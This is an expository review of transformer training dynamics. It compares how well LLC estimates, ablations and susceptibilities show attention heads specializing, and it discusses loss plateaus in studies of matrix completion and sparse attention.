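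The formula for quadratic losses suggests why the two measures agree only in part. A direction with small curvature contributes to the estimated LLC roughly in proportion to that curvature, but no direction can contribute more than 1/2. The largest curvature in this network reached about 5,000 during training, which is enough to dominate the Hessian trace but still adds no more than 1/2 to the estimated LLC.

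Ablation scores also separated several types of head. The scores for 0:1, 0:4 and 1:7 rose during LM4, while 1:6 was again harder to distinguish. Wang and colleagues also replaced each head's output with its output on an unrelated text, and the final ranking of heads by the resulting damage was close to the ranking by LLC. Measuring the LLC involves changing weights, whereas replacing outputs changes activations, so the agreement between the two methods supports the claim that the heads had come to differ.

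Three more training runs produced similar curves. Each had one current-token head, but its position varied. Two of the four runs, including the original, ended with two induction heads, and the other two with one. Permutation symmetry explains the varying position but not the varying number of induction heads.

Clusters fitted to the original run mostly carried over to the other runs, with some mistakes in the first layer. Some runs had no LM3, the stage in which the whole network's LLC falls. Hoogland and colleagues found LM1 through LM4 in all five of their runs, but they used different sampling settings, which could account for the disagreement.

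### Did the heads start with equal roles?

If two heads in a layer had exactly equal roles, perturbing either one would have the same effect, so their weight-refined local learning coefficients (LLCs) would be equal. But heads with equal LLCs can have different roles. For example, the losses $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ have the same LLC even if one weight helps with brackets and the other with dates.

The first stage makes this a serious problem. During LM1, the model predicts the next token from the current one, which a transformer can do with only its input and output layers. Wang and colleagues compare the model at this point to one without attention layers. The heads' curves may therefore start out similar because the heads are all still doing very little, whereas on the theory's plateau all units have already learned the same useful thing.

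The relevant period for the theory is therefore LM2, when the model starts to use earlier tokens and the heads have useful roles. At step 8,500, many first-layer heads shared the broad role of predicting short sequences, but they seemed to predict different ones, such as "years ago" for head 0:0 and "Fitzgerald" for head 0:7.

Even this difference is uncertain, because Wang and colleagues removed one head at a time. If two heads both predicted "Fitzgerald", the word might not appear among the tokens most affected by removing either one.

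Some heads also began forming distinctive connections before their roles became visible. Hoogland and colleagues compared the directions that first-layer heads write to with those that second-layer heads read from. The heads that later became previous-token and induction heads began to share these directions during LM2, before the model's outputs or attention patterns changed measurably. Weights that differ before roles do fit the theory's account of a growing difference between similar heads. They would also fit an induction circuit whose parts strengthen each other without any similar heads growing apart.

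The estimator is also least reliable near a symmetric plateau. The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, but the plateau in the theory is a saddle point. Perturbing the weights in the saddle's downhill directions lowers the estimate and can make it negative. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training by keeping the perturbed weights close to the checkpoint, but why this works is an open theoretical question.

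The accuracy of LLC estimates is hard to check, even at a minimum of the loss, because nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer. *The Local Learning Coefficient* compares estimates with known values in 299 experiments on deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. The sampler's suitable step size varied between networks and between regions of the same network's weight space. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values.

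A better test would use the same estimator on pairs of heads. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the strengths of two heads that can replace each other, with loss $(w_1+w_2-1)^2$. Each weight has an LLC of 1/2 when the other is fixed. The pair also has an LLC of 1/2, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. If the heads do separate jobs, with loss $(w_1-1)^2+(w_2-1)^2$, the pair has an LLC of 1. Heads that share a role and then specialize should therefore have a joint LLC that starts well below the sum of their separate LLCs and then approaches it.

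Wang and colleagues estimated a joint value for the two induction heads on code, but they used it to identify when in-context learning emerged, not to test whether the heads share work. That test would need weaker localization than they used, because at $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$ the interchangeable pair in the example has a joint estimate of 0.19 and separate estimates that sum to 0.23, a gap that would be easy to miss. With checkpoints every 10 steps, researchers could also measure the similarity of attention patterns within each layer and plot it against the loss from the start of LM2.

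### Susceptibilities

Later studies use a related measure called susceptibility, which describes how a component responds to a small change in the data. Researchers average the loss over perturbations of the component's weights, then measure how that average changes as a chosen kind of example becomes more common. Susceptibility is positive if the average rises and negative if it falls.

Susceptibilities could distinguish two heads with equal LLCs. Measuring a head's response to code, legal text, dates and many other kinds of data gives a profile of that head. Similar profiles would not prove that two heads do the same work, but comparing profiles over training would test for shared roles more directly than comparing two complexity values.

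*Structural Inference* (2025) uses susceptibilities to interpret small language models. *Embryology of a Language Model* applies susceptibilities to the attention heads of the two-layer model that Wang and colleagues studied, and to three more models trained with different starting weights and data order.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) tracks susceptibility during the training of a model that learns how particles move. The attention heads' susceptibility to states with many collisions was positive early in training, then quickly became negative at about the time the model learned to predict collisions. Restricting the measurement to the heads revealed this change, whereas the susceptibility of the whole model stayed flat. The change in sign shows that the heads contributed to the new ability, but because the experiment treats them all as one component,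 it can't show whether they divided the work or all learned to do it together.

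## Loss plateaus in transformers trained on matrix completion

In most of the language models described so far, the loss was already falling before its sharp drop. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a small transformer to fill in the missing entries of a matrix, and its loss stayed almost flat for thousands of steps before falling sharply. The heads contributed almost nothing to the output during this plateau, and a transformer with only one head had a similar plateau. A plateau therefore does not show that a network's heads are interchangeable and share a useful role.

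### Filling in a low-rank matrix

In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. Gopalani and colleagues illustrate the task with this example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&?&3\\1&-2&?\\-2&4&?\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&-2&3\\1&-2&3\\-2&4&-6\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column shows that the third row is −2 times the first, so the last entry must be $-2\cdot3=-6$. This calculation uses one entry from the gap's row, one from its column, and the entry that shares a column with the former and a row with the latter. A network that fills gaps therefore has to combine information from particular positions, which a transformer does through its attention heads.

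The experiment used 7×7 matrices of rank two. Each entry was the sum of two products, $u_1v_1+u_2v_2$, whose factors were random numbers between −1 and 1. A BERT-style network with four layers and eight attention heads per layer received the 49 entries as tokens, with about 30 percent hidden, and had to output the whole matrix. The loss was the mean squared error over all entries, both observed and hidden. Every training step used 256 new matrices and the same learning rate, so neither memorized examples nor a change in the learning rate can explain a sudden drop in the loss.

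### The copying phase

During the plateau, the network copied the observed entries and predicted zero for the missing ones. Each factor has variance 1/3, so each product has variance 1/9 and each entry has variance 2/9, or about 0.222. Predicting zero for the missing 30 percent and copying the rest therefore gives a loss of $0.3\cdot0.222\approx0.067$, which is the height of the plateau. At step 4,000, the measured error at the missing entries was 0.224.

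To confirm that the network was copying, Gopalani and colleagues replaced the token that marks a gap with the token for 0.44. The network output almost exactly 0.44 in the gaps. It also copied matrices of unrelated random numbers, whose gaps cannot be worked out from the other entries. Even at step 14,000, its outputs in ordinary gaps were within about 0.004 of zero, so they showed no sign of the coming change.

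The loss dropped steeply near step 15,000 and was about 0.004 by step 50,000. Gopalani and colleagues compared the transformer with nuclear-norm minimization, a standard method that looks for the matrix with the smallest sum of singular values (the nuclear norm) among those that match the observed entries. A version that allows small mismatches reached a loss of about 0.012 at best. The transformer's solutions had lower error but a larger nuclear norm, so it had not simply learned the standard method. The transformer had the advantage of being trained on exactly this kind of matrix. The two methods performed about equally well on most other kinds tested.

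In the theory, the loss on the plateau equals that of a network with a single hidden unit. The plateau in matrix completion instead matches the loss of a network without attention, which has no information about the other entries, so its best guess for a missing entry is zero.

A variant of the experiment supports this reading. Gopalani and colleagues trained a two-layer GPT-style network that reads the incomplete matrix and then writes out the completed one. The network must attend back to an entry to copy it, and the sudden drop in loss came when it learned to copy.

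### Attention heads before and after the drop

Gopalani and colleagues tested the heads by making each one spread its attention evenly over all 49 tokens and, separately, by swapping the query, key and value weights between the checkpoints at steps 4,000 and 50,000. The table gives the mean squared error at observed and missing entries.

| Change to the heads | Step 4,000: observed / missing | Step 50,000: observed / missing |
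|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0003 / 0.224 | 0.0001 / 0.013 |
| Even attention in all heads | 0.0003 / 0.224 | 0.0037 / 0.218 |
| Weights from the other checkpoint | 0.0050 / 0.225 | 0.0010 / not reported |

Before the loss dropped, switching off selective attention made no difference. After the drop, switching it off undid nearly all the improvement in predicting missing entries, though the network could still copy observed entries fairly well.

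The finished attention weights did not help the early network, so the rest of the network could not yet use them. One missing part was probably the positional embeddings, the learned vectors that encode each token's place in the matrix. Embeddings for positions in the same column clustered together only after the drop. When Gopalani and colleagues shuffled the finished network's positional embeddings, its error at missing entries rose to 0.569, worse than always guessing zero. The token embeddings, which encode the numbers themselves, were already close to their final arrangement before the drop.

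At step 4,000, the attention patterns had no clear structure. By the end of training, many heads attended to the same row as the entry they were processing, others to the same column, and some in the last layer to the entry itself. More specific roles became visible when whole rows were mostly hidden. Nine heads in the second and third layers ignored the hidden entries in various ways or picked out the one observed entry in a masked row. Making attention uniform in all nine raised the loss from 0.004 to 0.057, close to the plateau. Doing the same to three heads that were active mainly in masked rows only doubled the original loss.

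The heads had therefore specialized by the end of training. But they had no effect on the output at step 4,000, so they could not have shared the useful role that the predicted signature requires at that point. They could still have shared one briefly later, since the ablation tested only that one step before the drop. Gopalani and colleagues did not measure how similar the heads were at any checkpoint.

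A 12-layer network with one head per layer reached about the same final loss with similar attention patterns, so the task does not require splitting the computation among heads in the same layer.

### A plateau with one attention head

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked for the cause of such plateaus in simpler tasks. Their main network has one layer and one head. It takes 16 numbers and outputs the first number, followed by the sum of each neighboring pair, modulo 17. For example, inputs beginning 3, 5, 16 give outputs beginning 3, 8, 4. The network uses linear attention, which omits the softmax, because an earlier study had attributed plateaus to the softmax. The plateau was longer with softmax attention.

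The network soon got the first output right, since that only requires copying, but failed on the sums. It also found partial solutions to other tasks. It learned the final carry first when adding multi-digit numbers, and when rearranging a sequence, it first output the right tokens in the wrong order.

Within about 50 steps, the outputs also became repetitive, with about 80 percent of them equal to the next one. Repetition was rare before training. At the same time, the network's internal vectors for different output positions became almost parallel, with an average cosine of about 0.95. Both effects faded as the network learned the task.

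Gopalani and Hu measured the share of the head's attention that went to the positions needed for each sum. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and much of the increase happened while the loss was barely changing, before it fell.

They then changed the attention during training. Multiplying it by 10 at the correct positions from the start shortened the plateau and lowered the peak cosine to about 0.6, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau. Increasing attention at the correct positions gives the network part of the answer, so faster learning is unsurprising. Comparing components is more informative. The remaining layers learned the task without a significant plateau when attention and embeddings were fixed at their final values, but the plateau remained when the feed-forward layer was fixed instead.

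This comparison also suggests that the hidden units in the feed-forward layer did not cause a symmetric plateau of their own. A network with one head still has many of these interchangeable units, but in the run with fixed attention they started from random weights and learned without a plateau.

### Similar tokens and similar heads

The cosine of 0.95 compares tokens at different positions, not heads. A network can have this kind of similarity without the high similarity between hidden units on the theory's plateau, and vice versa. For example, a single head makes the tokens alike if it adds the same vector at every position. Two identical heads that each attend to the previous token pass on different information at each position.

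A simple calculation shows how one head could produce the observed value. Suppose that the tokens start as orthogonal vectors of length 1, and that attention adds to each of them the same vector of length $k$, at right angles to them all. The cosine between any two tokens becomes

$$\frac{k^2}{1+k^2},$$

which is 0.95 when $k\approx4.4$. Gopalani and Hu's measurements fit this picture. The tokens were not nearly parallel before the attention layer, but they were afterward, and their vectors had also grown much longer.

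They found similar effects early in language-model pretraining. They had Pythia models generate eight tokens in answer to each of 100 questions, and compared the token vectors in the last layer. The average cosine similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and exceeded 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. Many of the early answers consisted of one token repeated, such as a line break. Because each generated token is fed back into the model as input, this repetition would make the vectors more similar in any case. The results show that token vectors become alike early in pretraining, but not that heads do or that the similarity keeps the loss from falling.

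### Why one attention pattern takes so long to learn

A solvable model suggests why learning attention can be slow even when there is only one pattern to learn. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues give a network $T$ random vectors with $d$ entries each. The target is a fixed matrix $W^*$ times the last vector. The network multiplies a weighted average of all the vectors by a learned matrix $W$, so it has to learn both $W^*$ and to attend to the last vector.

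Let $w$ measure how far $W$ has grown in the direction of $W^*$, and let $\Delta a$ be the lead of the last vector's attention score over the others. Both start at zero, and at first they change at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\frac{1+\Delta a}{T\sqrt d},\qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt}\approx\frac{w}{T\sqrt d}.$$

$W$ learns slowly because the relevant vector makes up only $1/T$ of the average. Attention has nothing to learn from until $W$ has made some progress. At time $0.1\,T\sqrt d$, $w$ is about 0.1 but $\Delta a$ is only 0.005. $W$ and attention then speed up each other's learning, like the parts of an induction circuit, and the loss falls suddenly. In simulations, the plateau's length was roughly proportional to $T\sqrt d$.

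The full equations also explain why the two parts are not equally important. If attention is correct from the start, $w$ approaches its final value exponentially, without a plateau. If $W$ is correct from the start, the attention $\alpha$ on the last vector still begins at $1/T$ and grows at a rate of about $\alpha^2$ while it is small. With $T=512$, it takes about 510 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 18 more to reach 0.5. This agrees with Gopalani and Hu's finding that fixing attention removes the plateau while fixing the feed-forward layer does not. When Gopalani and colleagues retrained only the attention layers of the matrix-completion network, with everything else at its final values, the loss still had a plateau. But that network had eight heads per layer, so this result alone would not rule out symmetry between heads as an explanation.

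Several heads can even solve a task without becoming different from one another. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer that must detect whether a sequence contains a particular symbol. In the one-head version, the output weights are again learned before attention is. If several heads start from identical zero weights, they stay identical throughout a training procedure that learns the task, and each contributes equally to the output.

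Evidence from networks with several heads supports the same conclusion. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads to compute 16 output bits, each of which depends on three particular input bits. The loss fell in sudden drops as the network learned one output bit after another. When they added the same bias toward the correct input bits to every head, the network learned smoothly and almost at once. This suggests that the plateaus did not come from heads being too alike, because adding the same bias to every head should not make the heads more different.

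They also copied attention patterns from one Pythia checkpoint to the one before it. Copying patterns from up to 16 heads was enough to give the earlier checkpoint most of a newly acquired ability, such as continuing a repeated sequence. But transplanting attention weights in the matrix-completion network had no benefit, perhaps because the receiving checkpoint was still about 11,000 steps before the drop in loss.

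### Heads that first learn the same pattern

Symmetry between heads can delay learning on other tasks. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion trained one-layer transformers on artificial sequences in which the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions that differ in importance. In a model with three heads, all three first attended mainly to the most important group. One head then moved to the second most important group, and later another moved to the third. The model's predictions changed in matching stages, at first resembling those of a model given only the most important group.

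Here the heads did share a useful role before they specialized. When Yüksel and colleagues initialized a simplified version of the network with identical heads, it learned the first pattern and then stopped learning. Smaller random differences between the initial attention weights slowed learning, as one would expect if the heads were escaping from a symmetric state.

A similar sequence could occur during the loss drop in matrix completion. For example, all the heads in a layer might first attend to the row of a missing entry, and some might then switch to its column. Neither step 4,000 nor step 50,000 would show this. A test would need to compare the eight heads in each layer at closely spaced checkpoints around step 15,000.
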